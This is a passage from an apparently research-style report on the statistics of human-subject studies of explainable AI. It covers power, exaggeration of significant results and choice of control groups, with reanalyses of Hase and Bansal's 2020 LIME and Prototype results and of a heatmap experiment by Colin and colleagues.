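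According to *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Coleman raised this problem in language research in 1964, and Herb Clark made it widely known with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" (1973). In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson later simulated tests that treat only people, or only items, as a random sample. In extreme cases, the false-positive rate was at least ten times the intended rate. The problem does not arise if researchers care only about the exact items in the test, but few people want to understand a model's behavior only on, say, the 30 film reviews they tested.

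Items also differ in difficulty. If both groups answer the same items, these differences cancel out when researchers subtract one group's accuracy from the other's. If the groups answer different items, one group may get an easier test. Kayser and colleagues avoided this by rotating their 80 images so that each appeared equally often with every type of explanation. This mattered because the images differed much more than the participants did (a variance of 0.400, compared with 0.056).

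If a replication reuses the original study's items, it may reproduce a gain that exists only on those items. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* therefore recommends a new set of items, and often a larger one.

### Estimating power by simulation

With this many sources of variation, a single formula becomes awkward. Card and colleagues recommend simulating the study instead:

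1. Assume a true effect and decide how much people and items vary, including how much the effect itself varies between them.
2. Generate an artificial set of answers with the planned number of people and items.
3. Run the planned significance test on those answers.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The power is the share of runs that give a significant result in the right direction.

The first step is the hardest because researchers have to guess the numbers. Card and colleagues suggest trying a range of values. They also published estimates from several large datasets in which people had rated computer-written text. They used these estimates to check a design in which three people rate each of 100 items, the most common design at a major language-processing conference in 2019. In a typical case, this design had less than 80% power unless one system beat the other by at least a fifth of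 the rating scale.

### Between-participant and within-participant designs

Within-participant designs need fewer people because differences in ability cancel out. If we ignore variation between items, detecting the same 5-point gain with 30 answers per person and ρ = 0.05 takes 240 people in total in a between-participant design. It takes only 93 if each person answers 15 questions with explanations and 15 without. If people did not differ in ability (ρ = 0), both designs would need 98.

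The figure of 93 assumes that explanations help everyone equally. If the gain varied between people with a standard deviation of 10 points, the study would need about 125 participants.

Carry-over can eliminate the saving in participants. If full carry-over halves the measured gain from 5 points to 2.5, a counterbalanced study needs about four times as many people as it would without carry-over. That is roughly 370, which is more than the between-participant design needs.

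Kayser and colleagues used a within-participant design with four conditions: no explanation, a heatmap, a written explanation, or both. They randomized the order of the conditions, added three-minute breaks, and told participants that each condition used a different AI model so that their opinion of one would not carry over to the next. Carry-over was a smaller risk here than in a simulation experiment because participants judged new X-rays with the explanation in view and did not have to learn how the model behaved.

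A before-and-after design with a control group uses half of each participant's 30 answers on the first test. If researchers subtract each person's first score from their second, they need about 189 people per group to detect a 5-point gain, compared with 120 if they use all 30 answers on the final test and simply compare the groups. Subtraction requires more people because scores from only 15 answers are noisy.

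Researchers can reduce the requirement to about 134 people per group by using the first score as a predictor in a regression, which weights it by how well it predicts the later score. If people differ more in ability, the first test is clearly worth the time. At ρ = 0.10, researchers need about 143 people per group with the regression and 191 with the simple comparison.

### Why significant results from weak studies exaggerate

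Low power also inflates the estimated gains that reach significance. Suppose explanations really add 5 points, but the researchers hoped for 10 and recruited 29 people per group. The standard error is about 3.6 points, so an estimate must be at least 7.1 points to be significant, and the study has a 28% chance of getting one that large. Across many such studies, the significant estimates of a gain would average about 9.4 points, nearly twice the true gain.

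This can happen even when nobody does anything wrong. The average of all the estimates would still be 5 points, but readers who see only the significant ones would think the gain is much larger. A team that based a follow-up on a published gain of 9.4 points would recruit about 33 people per group, when it needs 120.

The exaggeration ratio is Gelman and Carlin's term for the average factor by which significant results overestimate the true effect. It is only 1.12 at 80% power, but exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below about 50%. When power is below about 10%, a significant result has a fair chance of being in the wrong direction.

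Gelman and Carlin's main example shows that even a large sample can be too small. In a survey of 2,972 people, the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a girl as their first child (p = 0.015). Other research suggests that differences of this kind are rarely more than a point or two. Gelman and Carlin calculated that if the true difference were 1 point, a statistically significant result from this survey would overestimate it eightfold on average and would have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

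This calculation needs an estimate of the true effect from outside the study. Using the study's own result is circular, because a lucky overestimate makes the study look more powerful than it was. Pilot studies can also overestimate the effect, because they are small and researchers tend to follow up the ones with exciting results.

*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that exaggeration ratios are useful for teaching but do little to help researchers design studies or interpret results. It favors other measures, including the critical effect size, which is the smallest estimate that would count as significant. In the example above, this is 7.1 points. Researchers can calculate it without guessing the true effect, and readers can see immediately that a study with 29 people per group could never have reported a significant gain of 5 points.

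### Testing several explanation methods

Each extra comparison adds another chance of a false positive. If researchers test five useless explanation methods at the 0.05 threshold, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one appears to work is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With 20 tests it is 64%. Comparing every method with the same control group makes the tests correlated, which lowers these figures somewhat. Separate tests on different datasets, outcomes or types of participant also count as extra comparisons.

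The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With five methods, each p-value has to be below 0.01. This lowers power, so researchers need more people. Detecting a 5-point gain would take about 178 people per group instead of 120, or nearly 1,100 people in total for five methods and a control.

The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, whereas Bonferroni limits the chance of getting any. Researchers rank the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the smallest with 0.05/k, the next with 2 × 0.05/k and so on, where k is the number of tests. They then find the largest p-value that passes and count it and all the smaller ones as significant. When Kayser and colleagues applied this correction, some of their effects were no longer significant,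 but the benefit of combining heatmaps with written explanations remained significant when the quality of the explanation matched the correctness of the AI.

The best-performing method's measured effect tends to be too large, and correcting the p-values does not fix this. With 29 people per group, the best of five methods with no real effect would beat the control by about 3 points on average, by chance alone.

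### Sample sizes in published studies

Most researchers who test explanations on people don't report any of these calculations. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 papers with user studies published between 2012 and July 2022. Of the 126 purely quantitative papers, 111 (88.1%) reported no power analysis. Among all 220, papers that justified their sample size tended to have larger samples.

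Peters and Carman found that 99 of the quantitative papers made at least one claim about people or users beyond the group studied, such as "users prefer more diverse local explanations". These papers did not have significantly larger samples than the more cautious ones (p = 0.061), but this is only weak evidence that sample size makes no difference to how broadly researchers generalise. When Peters and Carman excluded papers that had not been peer reviewed, the difference in sample size was significant (p = 0.027), although the estimated correlation was similar (0.17 and 0.21).

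Many explainability papers include no human test. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had titles or abstracts with terms that suggested human testing, and 128 of those (0.7% of the total) tested an explanation method on people. Of the 128, 13 did not report how many people took part.

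The true share is probably higher. The search matched "user" or "human" followed by words such as "experiment", "test" or "evaluation", but not "study", so it could miss an abstract that mentions only a "user study". Peters and Carman had already found 220 papers with user studies by mid-2022, though they included papers that did not propose a new method. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five tested explanations on users. They note that even if their search had missed nine out of ten human tests, the share would still be only 7%.

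Newer reviews suggest samples are still small. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) covered 121 user studies with an average of 95 participants, and 81 of the studies had fewer than 100. If 95 people were split into two groups and made 30 predictions each, the minimum detectable effect would be about 8 points at ρ = 0.05. With four groups, it would be about 11 points.

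Samples are smaller still in medicine, where participants are hard to find. Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, found an average of 34.5 participants across 82 studies. Of the purely quantitative studies, 21 had 16 participants or fewer, and only 6 of those mentioned the small sample as a limitation. A study with two groups of eight people could reliably detect only gains of about 18 points or more. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues recommend in-depth interviews instead of a statistical test when researchers expect to find only a few participants.

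Some recent studies do plan their sample size. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), which tested a chatbot that corrects misreadings of AI explanations, recruited 320 people after a power calculation gave a target of 318, or 53 in each of six conditions. The calculation assumed a "medium" effect, a conventional label that gives little information about accuracy. With ten questions per person, a starting accuracy of 60% and ρ = 0.05, the study could reliably detect a difference of about 10 points or more between two conditions. For the four questions that people could answer from the explanation alone, the difference would have to be about 14 points.

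## Do the gains in the 2020 test of five explanation methods hold up?

The best-known test of this kind was small by these standards. Hase and Bansal compared five explanation methods and found two statistically significant gains. LIME raised accuracy on census records by 11.25 percentage points, and Prototype raised accuracy in counterfactual tests by 9.53 points. Neither gain is secure, because both lose significance after a correction for the number of comparisons. LIME's gain also probably comes from only three or four people, and Prototype's is hard to distinguish from a rise that occurred with all five methods. LIME's gain is more credible, though its true size could range from almost nothing to about 20 points.

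### The methods and the participants

Participants predicted how a model would classify film reviews or census records, with help from one of five kinds of explanation:

- LIME lists five words or attributes with their weights, along with the model's predicted output.
- Anchor gives an if-then rule: when certain words or values are present, the model will very probably give the same output.
- Prototype shows the most similar stored training example and the features that made it similar.
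- Decision Boundary edits the input one step at a time until the model's output flips.
- Composite combines the other four.

Prototype is itself a classifier and explains its own decisions, while LIME, Anchor and Decision Boundary explain a separate neural network. Participants who saw Prototype explanations may therefore have had an easier or harder model to predict.

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates and excluded three, two for low scores on a screening test and one for finishing far too quickly. They assigned each student at random to one of the ten combinations of method and dataset. Ten students came back for a second combination, which brought the total to 39 user tests and 2,166 responses. Once every combination had at least three complete tests, they assigned all the remaining students to Composite.

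Both tests followed the before-and-after procedures described earlier. For the counterfactual test, the researchers changed one to three attributes of a census record at random, or replaced up to five words of a review (where possible) with similar words. They made 10,000 such edits of each input, then randomly picked one that kept or flipped the model's output, as the item required.

### What changed after the explanations

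Hase and Bansal published the changes in two tables based on the same responses, one split by dataset (combining the two kinds of test) and the other split by kind of test (combining the datasets). The table below shows both, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals. The averages in the last row are this report's own calculations.

| | Film reviews | Census records | Forward tests | Counterfactual tests |
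|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.67% | 70.74% | 69.71% | 63.13% |
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | +11.25 ± 8.83 | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
| Anchor | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | +9.53 ± 8.55 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |
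| Average of the five | +1.65 | +4.71 | +0.19 | +6.06 |

Only LIME on census records (p = 0.014) and Prototype in counterfactual tests (p = 0.032) reached significance.

Hase and Bansal concluded that LIME improved both forward and counterfactual simulation on census records, but the 11.25-point gain combines the two tests. The published numbers would fit a gain of about 11 points in each, or a larger gain in one and little in the other. Similarly, the 9.53-point gain for Prototype combines reviews and census records.

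These percentages rest on few answers per item. For the review that "pretty much sucks", the LIME and Prototype groups together got three of six predictions right before the explanations and five of six afterwards.

Hase and Bansal also described a case in which the explanations didn't help. The model labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive and the altered version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", negative. After seeing the explanations, participants got only 7 of 13 predictions right, and no method improved on its first-round score. LIME had given every listed word a weight below 0.04, against a baseline of 0.91, so it gave no sign that the output would flip. Anchor's rule depended on "bittersweet", which the edit had removed.

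Hase and Bansal acknowledge that edits like this produce sentences no reviewer would write. They defend the test on the grounds that a model will still respond to such inputs, and people may want to know how. But a gain on these items may not carry over to ordinary reviews.

### Ratings did not predict accuracy

During the second round, students rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed "why the system thought what it did". LIME and Composite got the highest average ratings on both datasets, but Composite brought no clear gain anywhere. Prototype had the lowest average rating on census records (4.20) but the largest gain in counterfactual tests.

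Hase and Bansal then checked whether students were more often right on items whose explanations they had rated highly. A rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points on reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 points on census records. They found no evidence of a link but noted that they had not ruled one out. Both ranges include an increase of 5 points. If every step on the scale came with an increase that large, accuracy would be about 20 points higher for explanations rated 6 than for those rated 2.

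The analysis also used accuracy in the second round, not improvement between rounds. A student who found an item easy might have answered correctly and rated the explanation highly even if it didn't help.

### How large a gain could the study detect?

The typical confidence interval in the table extends about 9.6 points on either side of the estimate, which implies a standard error of about 4.9 points and a minimum detectable effect of about 14 points. The minimum detectable effect ranges from about 11 to 19 points across the 20 comparisons.

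With a standard error of 4.9, the study had about a 17% chance of detecting a true gain of 5 points and about an even chance of detecting a gain of 10. If the true gain were 5 points, estimates that reached significance would average about 12. So estimates of 11.25 and 9.53 are about what a study of this size would report if the true gains were much smaller.

The low power also limits what readers can conclude from the other 18 comparisons. Hase and Bansal say that their intervals are wide, the results should be read with caution, and some of the other methods may help. For example, they could not rule out that Composite raises accuracy on reviews by almost 15 points.

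The small number of students is a bigger problem than the number of responses. Each user test produced about 56 responses on average, so the 179 responses for LIME on census records probably came from three or four students. The 192 counterfactual responses for Prototype came from about seven user tests. Hase and Bansal calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly redrawing both students and items at random from their data. If a group has only three students, one redraw in nine contains the same student three times. Three people are too few for any method to estimate reliably how much a gain varies among students in general.

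Everyone working on a dataset also saw the same items. This made the groups comparable, but Hase and Bansal point out that each extra test therefore added less information. Recruiting more students for the same 16 or 32 items would not have shown whether the gains extend to other reviews or records.

### Twenty comparisons from one set of responses

If none of the methods had any effect, 20 comparisons at the 0.05 threshold would produce one significant result on average, equally likely to be a gain or a loss. Hase and Bansal found two gains, slightly more than chance alone would usually produce. The 20 comparisons are also not independent, because both tables use the same responses.

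A Bonferroni correction for the ten comparisons within each table lowers the significance threshold to 0.005, and neither p-value (0.014 and 0.032) meets it. Neither result is significant under the Benjamini-Hochberg correction either. LIME would narrowly miss significance even if the five comparisons on census records were treated as a separate question, which would raise the Bonferroni threshold to 0.01.

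Hase and Bansal applied no such correction, as a newsletter's summary of their study mentions. Hase and Shen (2021) reprinted that summary in *Opinions on Interpretable Machine Learning and 70 Summaries of Recent Papers*.

LIME's interval, widened to match the 0.005 threshold, runs from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 24. Most of that range is gains, some very large, so failing the correction does not show that LIME is useless.

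### Did students improve just because it was their second attempt?

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) object that first testing everyone without explanations creates "learning effects that can heavily bias their results". They assigned different people to each condition in their own experiment.

Colin and colleagues are right in principle, because by the second round the students had more practice as well as the explanations. Hase and Bansal therefore claimed too much when they wrote that the design made any improvement in that round "attributable only to the addition of explanations". They reasoned that the items were the same in both rounds and only the explanations were new.

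The results offer some evidence on whether practice produced the gains. Practice should help people whichever explanation they see, so it should raise scores for all five methods. In forward tests, scores fell for three methods and rose for two, with an average change of +0.2 points. In counterfactual tests, scores rose for all five, by an average of 6.1 points.

The forward result counts against the objection, because practice should have mattered more in the forward test. Students went back over 16 examples of the model's behaviour between rounds, which gave them a second chance to learn from its outputs. In the counterfactual test, the explanations were the only new information they saw about the model.

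Practice would be a more serious problem if students had received feedback on the first round, but neither the main text nor the appendix describes any. Students worked through spreadsheets while an experimenter guided them from file to file. The counterfactual sheet showed the original input, its true label, the model's output, the explanation and the altered version, with empty columns for the rating and the prediction, but it did not show the model's output for the altered version. Students therefore seem to have had no way to find out which of their first answers were wrong, and people often improve little when they repeat a task without feedback.

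Even so, something seems to have raised the counterfactual scores for every method. If the errors of the five groups are independent, the average gain of 6.1 points has a 95% interval of about 1.7 to 10.4. The real uncertainty is probably greater, since the groups answered the same items and ten students took part twice. Practice is one possible cause. Students may also have thought harder about each item because they had more to read and a rating to give. Or the explanations may all have helped to a similar degree. Hase and Bansal suggest that Prototype explanations may work only when people can see them next to the input, as they could in the counterfactual test but not in the forward one.

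Only a group that repeated the test without explanations could separate these causes. In its absence, the other methods offer a rough substitute, because their users also had a second attempt and extra material to read:

| | Gain | Average gain of the other four methods | Difference (approximate 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, counterfactual tests | 9.5 | 5.2 | 4.3 (−5.6 to 14.2) |
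| LIME, census records | 11.3 | 3.1 | 8.2 (−1.9 to 18.3) |

Less than half of Prototype's gain remains, and a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Almost three-quarters of LIME's gain remains, but its interval also includes zero. This comparison is strict because any real benefit of the other four methods reduces the gain measured for LIME or Prototype.

Members of the Composite group saw LIME's explanations along with the other three, yet they improved by only 0.33 points on census records, which is another reason to doubt LIME's gain. The extra material may have made the useful part harder to find. The difference of about 11 points between the LIME and Composite groups may also be due to chance, since its margin of error is about 14.

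The difference between the forward and counterfactual tests is also uncertain. The average changes differ by 5.9 points, with a p-value of about 0.06 if the errors are independent. Practice may still have helped in the forward test, where the average change was near zero, because the interval includes a shared gain of more than 4 points. Tiredness or confusing explanations could also have cancelled out some improvement.

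Colin and colleagues' second objection is that students saw the true labels of the examples, which "serve no purpose and can bias participants". The labels could affect how well students did overall, but they do not explain a rise between rounds, because students saw them in both.

### Regression to the mean

A group that was unlucky on its first attempt tends to do better on its second, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Suppose a group of students would average 70% in the long run but scores 62% in the first round because of unlucky guesses. Its most likely score in the second round is 70%, an eight-point rise without any learning. In the same way, a lucky group can appear to get worse.

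In Hase and Bansal's check, only one of the groups with top gains had not started above average, and it started within 1.15 points of the average. Even if bad luck alone caused its lower starting score, a return to the average would explain at most 1.15 points of its gain.

They also adjusted the starting scores with a random effects model, which combines each group's score with the average across all groups. In the example above, the model might raise the starting estimate from 62% to 67%, which would shrink the apparent gain from eight points to three.

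Such a model normally pulls high scores down as well, which makes the gains of groups that started well look larger. This adjustment is correct if those groups had just been lucky, but it exaggerates their gains if they really were better at the task. Hase and Bansal did not publish each group's starting score, so readers cannot tell how much the adjustment mattered. In their conference slides, they describe LIME's gain as a rise from 70.74% to 81.99%, but 70.74% is the average for all the students who worked on census records, not the score of those who saw LIME.

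### Later studies with the same design

Other researchers have reused the before-and-after forward test, and their results do not suggest that a second attempt reliably raises scores. *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (2023) describes an experiment with 241 students and staff at a university. They read 20 product reviews with a model's classifications, predicted its output for 10 more, and repeated the predictions after seeing explanations. When the researchers grouped participants by field, only the natural scientists became more accurate, by 4.5%. If practice alone raised forward-test scores by several points, more groups should have improved, unless the explanations made their predictions worse.

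In one later experiment, LIME seemed to make people's predictions worse. Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, asked people to predict whether a detector would classify a document as written by a human or a machine. Participants who saw LIME explanations did 13.12% worse in the second round (p = 0.006), although participants rated LIME the most useful of the three methods tested. The changes for the other two methods were not significant. Practice cannot explain a drop in performance, but Schoenegger and colleagues warn that their measure makes it hard to separate the effect of explanations from growing familiarity. Even if LIME helped people with predictions about census records, it does not help with every model.

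*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), which also used data in table form, reports a result closer to that of the 2020 test. Participants improved significantly after studying LIME explanations of altered and misclassified examples, as did those who studied explanations from SHAP, another method that scores each feature. But as in the 2020 test, nobody repeated the task without explanations.

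*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) uses LIME's gain as a benchmark. It proposes testing explanations on a trained AI model before recruiting people, and compares the results with human accuracies of 81.9% with LIME and 70.7% without explanations. It labels these figures forward simulation, although they combine forward and counterfactual tests. The AI model did best with LIME, as the students had, but it was given an explanation of every test input, whereas students in the forward test had no explanations of the test inputs. Its success shows that LIME's output contains information about the decision of the model being explained, not that people can learn from examples and apply what they learned to new cases.

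In a later talk, *Explainable Machine Learning in NLP*, Hase describes the 2020 results as corroborated by two follow-up studies. One, by Colin and colleagues, tested six kinds of heatmap on images but neither LIME nor Prototype, so it cannot confirm either of the two gains. The other, *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), cites the 2020 experiment mainly for finding no definite benefit in forward tests on text. Hase's slides do not address the objection about order.

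## What should the comparison group see?

The main comparison group should see the same examples as the explanation group, but without the explanations. A second group should see placebo explanations, to control for extra attention. Colin and colleagues used both controls in a large experiment with heatmaps. The best heatmaps raised accuracy by 8 to 21 percentage points on two tasks, but no heatmap clearly helped on a third.

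### What each control rules out

| What the comparison group sees | What it rules out as the cause of a gain | What could still cause the gain |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | Prior knowledge and guessing | Learning from examples, extra attention, the explanations |
| The same examples without explanations | Learning from examples as well | Extra attention or time, the content of the explanations |
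| The same examples with placebo explanations | Extra attention as well | The content of the explanations, or a placebo that misleads people |
| The same examples with equal time or information | Extra study time, or facts that a simpler display could supply | The way the explanations present those facts |

Most researchers show the comparison group the same screen without the explanations, according to *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018). The survey also describes a proposal to show placebo explanations instead, because people may respond well to anything that looks like a reason. In one experiment it cites, people were more willing to grant a request that came with a justification, even a meaningless one. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) recommends a group without explanations and, for studies that compare several methods,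 a group that sees some other material, such as random explanations.

With both groups, researchers can split a gain into two parts:

explanation effect = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy with placebo) + (accuracy with placebo − accuracy without explanations)

The first part is the effect of the content, and the second is the effect of having something extra to look at. Researchers who compare the explanation only with a placebo can't tell whether the explanation helped or the placebo hurt, since either would produce a gap between the groups.

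A placebo that contains no information and does no harm is hard to make. Researchers can highlight words at random, as in a study of deception detection that *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses, but participants may notice that the highlights make no sense. Researchers can also show each participant a genuine explanation of a different case. This keeps the style and length realistic but may reveal something true about the model. If a model always relies heavily on floor area, an explanation of the price it predicts for one apartment also helps people guess what it will predict for another.

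Equal time matters because explanations take time to read. If the control group spent that time on more examples, the experiment would show whether explanations are a better use of it. Equal information matters when an explanation includes a fact that researchers could present more simply. For example, a control group for LIME could see only the model's predicted probability. *Explanations are a Means to an End* describes a sentiment classification study with a similar control group, which saw the model's confidence but no explanation.

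### How Colin and colleagues tested heatmaps

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 crowdworkers, paid each a flat $1.40, and analysed data from the 723 who passed their screening. They ran three tasks with eight conditions each, which left about 30 people per condition. In each task, six conditions used different heatmap methods, one had no explanations, and one had a placebo. Each person took part in only one condition, which avoided the fixed order the researchers had criticised in the 2020 test.

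Each session had three rounds. In each round, participants studied five images with the model's output, and with a heatmap if their condition included one. They then predicted the model's output on seven new images, shown without heatmaps so that these couldn't reveal the answer. The five training images stayed available during the test so that participants had less to remember. In total, each person studied 15 examples and made 21 predictions.

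The placebo was a map of the visually striking parts of each image. A model of human attention produced it without using the classifier, so it looked like an explanation but contained no information about how the classifier worked.

The tasks differed in what participants had to discover:

- **Husky or wolf.** The researchers used a deliberately biased classifier that relied on the background, such as snow or grass, and not on the animal. The researchers balanced the images by correctness.
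- **Leaves.** The classifier separated two plant families that people can't tell apart by leaf shape. Participants had to notice finer details such as veins and edges. The researchers did not try to control for prior knowledge, because they did not expect crowdworkers to know any botany.
- **Foxes.** The classifier, trained on a large photo collection called ImageNet, often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The researchers balanced these images by correctness too.

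Colin and colleagues summarised the results with a Utility score. After K training examples, it is:

Utility-K = accuracy with explanations / accuracy without explanations

The overall Utility score combines the three rounds (K = 5, 10 and 15) and is close to the ratio of the average accuracies. A score of 1 means no gain, and a score of 1.34 means accuracy was 34% higher in relative terms, not 34 percentage points higher.

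Utility scores from different tasks are hard to compare, because the highest possible score depends on the baseline. People without explanations averaged 61.6% on huskies and wolves, so a perfect score would give a Utility of 1.62. On leaves they averaged 75.2%, so the maximum was 1.33.

The table shows accuracy averaged over the three rounds, with the Utility score in brackets. An asterisk marks a significant gain over the group without explanations.

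| | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Placebo | 58.6% (0.95) | 76.7% (1.02) | 56.1% (0.94) |
| Saliency | 65.6% (1.06) | 84.8%* (1.13) | 60.0% (1.00) |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% (1.15) | 83.4%* (1.11) | 58.7% (0.98) |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0%* (1.20) | 85.0%* (1.13) | 55.6% (0.93) |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5%* (1.34) | 82.6% (1.10) | 53.7% (0.90) |
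| Occlusion | 74.9%* (1.22) | 82.6% (1.10) | 55.4% (0.92) |
| Gradient × Input | 65.7% (1.06) | 79.6% (1.05) | 56.7% (0.95) |

On the husky and wolf task, Grad-CAM raised accuracy by about 21 points (p < 0.001), Occlusion by 13 (p = 0.01) and SmoothGrad by 12 (p = 0.034). On the leaf task, SmoothGrad and Saliency each raised it by about 10 points (p = 0.007 and p = 0.004), and Integrated Gradients by 8 (p = 0.03). These p-values include a correction for multiple comparisons. Colin and colleagues describe the overall effect of the conditions as medium on the husky and wolf task and small on the leaf task.

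The best method depended on the task. Saliency, which marks the individual pixels that most affect the output, was among the weakest on huskies and wolves and among the best on leaves. The researchers suggest that its speckled maps suit fine details like leaf veins, while Grad-CAM's broad patches suit large areas like a snowy background.

People without heatmaps scored 12 points above chance on huskies and wolves and 25 points above chance on leaves, so they seem to have learned a good deal from the examples alone.

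Extra time is unlikely to explain Grad-CAM's lead. On huskies and wolves, its users took about 169 seconds on average, compared with 208 to 221 seconds for the other five heatmaps. Colin and colleagues found no link between time and usefulness across the methods. But they compared times only among the heatmap groups, so their comparison can't show whether heatmaps made people take longer than they would have without them.

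### Did the placebo make predictions worse?

Colin and colleagues say that the placebo reduced people's ability to predict the classifier, "suggesting that giving a wrong explanation is worse than giving no explanations at all". Their results do not support this. The placebo group did slightly worse than the no-explanation group on two tasks and slightly better on the third, and the researchers report no significance test of the difference.

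Readers can estimate the uncertainty from the published F statistics, which compare the variation between groups with the variation within them:

variance within groups = people per group × variance of the group averages / F

For the foxes, the variance of the eight group averages is about 5.3 and F is 1.26, so the variance within groups is about 30 × 5.3 / 1.26 = 126. The standard deviation of individual scores is therefore about 11 points, and the difference between two groups of 30 has a standard error of about 2.9 points. On the other two tasks, standard errors estimated this way give p-values close to the published ones, which suggests the method works reasonably well here.

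| Task | Placebo minus no explanations | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | −3.0 points | −10 to +4 |
| Leaves | +1.6 points | −3 to +7 |
| Foxes | −3.8 points | −10 to +2 |
| Average of the three | −1.8 points | −5 to +2 |

None of these differences is significant. The placebo may have lowered accuracy by a few points or had no effect, but it probably didn't raise accuracy by much. This counts against the idea that any heatmap improves predictions by making people look harder.

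Most of the significant gains remain significant against the placebo group. On huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad beat the placebo by 15 to 24 points, well above the 11 or so needed for significance after the same correction. On leaves, the threshold is about 7.7 points. Saliency and SmoothGrad narrowly exceed it, at 8.0 and 8.3, while Integrated Gradients falls short at 6.7.

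The comparison with the placebo may slightly overstate how much the real heatmaps helped on huskies and wolves. A placebo map of striking regions could draw participants' attention to the animal when they needed to notice the background, so the comparison with no explanations gives the safer estimate.

### What could 30 people per group detect?

With a standard error of 2.9 points, the minimum detectable effect on the fox task was about 8 points for a single comparison and about 11 after correcting for comparing eight groups. If one heatmap had truly raised accuracy by 5 points, the experiment would have had about a 40% chance of detecting the gain without the correction and 9% with it.

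Saliency users did about as well as people without explanations, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of almost 6 points to a gain of almost 6. The fox result therefore does not show that each method is useless.

The six methods together provide stronger evidence. On average, people with heatmaps scored 3.3 points lower than people without them, with an interval from about −7.6 to +1.1. Heatmaps as a group are therefore unlikely to have raised accuracy by more than about a point on these images, and the interval rules out a gain as large as Grad-CAM's 21 points on huskies and wolves.

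It is less clear how far this applies to other difficult tasks. Fel (2024), a co-author of the experiment, concludes in *Sparks of Explainability* that heatmaps are ineffective in complex scenarios but good enough for finding biases in simpler ones. The fox task used one pair of similar species and 21 predictions per person, which is weak evidence for such a general claim.

The experiment also provides estimates of ρ, which measures how much people differ, from tasks in which they did predict a model's output. Based on the spread of individual scores, ρ is about 0.05 for huskies and wolves, 0.015 for leaves and almost zero for foxes. The low value for foxes makes sense if few people in any group worked out what the classifier was doing, because their scores would then differ mainly by chance.

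### Why a new method needs a new control group

Colin and colleagues argue that because each person sees only one condition, researchers can test a new method on its own and still compare it with older ones. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) tested concept-based explanations this way. The method shows groups of image patches that represent what a classifier has detected, such as a chainsaw's blade or engine, and maps where each concept appears. The study used the same three tasks and recruited 22 to 32 people for each new condition, but reused the earlier no-explanation and placebo results.

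CRAFT's Utility scores were 1.53 on huskies and wolves, 1.15 on leaves and 0.87 on foxes. The researchers call the improvement on the first two tasks significant, but report no significance tests for these scores.

The first result is convincing even without a new control group. People who saw CRAFT explanations correctly predicted 94.5% of the classifier's outputs, 33 points more than the old control group, and a different mix of crowdworkers could hardly explain such a large gap. On leaves, CRAFT averaged 86.1% and SmoothGrad 85.0%, so the experiment gives no good reason to prefer either method.

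The fox results are harder to interpret. Fel and colleagues tested three concept-based explanations: CRAFT, a version of CRAFT without the maps, and an older method called ACE. The three groups averaged 52.2%, 52.8% and 47.0%, all below the old control group's 59.9%. The concepts may have misled people. But the new participants may also have been less able or less careful, since the researchers accepted crowdworkers with 5,000 completed tasks, while the earlier experiment required 10,000 or a special quality rating. A new control group of about 30 people could have helped separate these possibilities, at a cost of about $50 per task, based on an estimate from the earlier experiment.

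Reusing a control group also reuses its sampling error. The old control group's average on the huskies and wolves task has a standard error of about 2.6 points. If its true average were 2.6 points higher, Grad-CAM's Utility would fall from 1.34 to 1.28, and every other method's score on that task would also fall, including any tested years later.

### When participants can calculate the answer

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes a much larger simulation experiment with a closely matched control. The 1,250 US crowdworkers worked with a model that predicted apartment prices in New York City. Everyone assigned to a model saw the same apartments, the same eight facts about each one and the same rounded predictions, and only the presentation of the model differed.

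Some participants saw the model's formula, including each feature's coefficient (weight). Others saw a black box that gave only the prediction. In both conditions, half saw a model that used two features and half saw one that used all eight, which made four groups of about 250 people. A fifth group had no model and only estimated prices.

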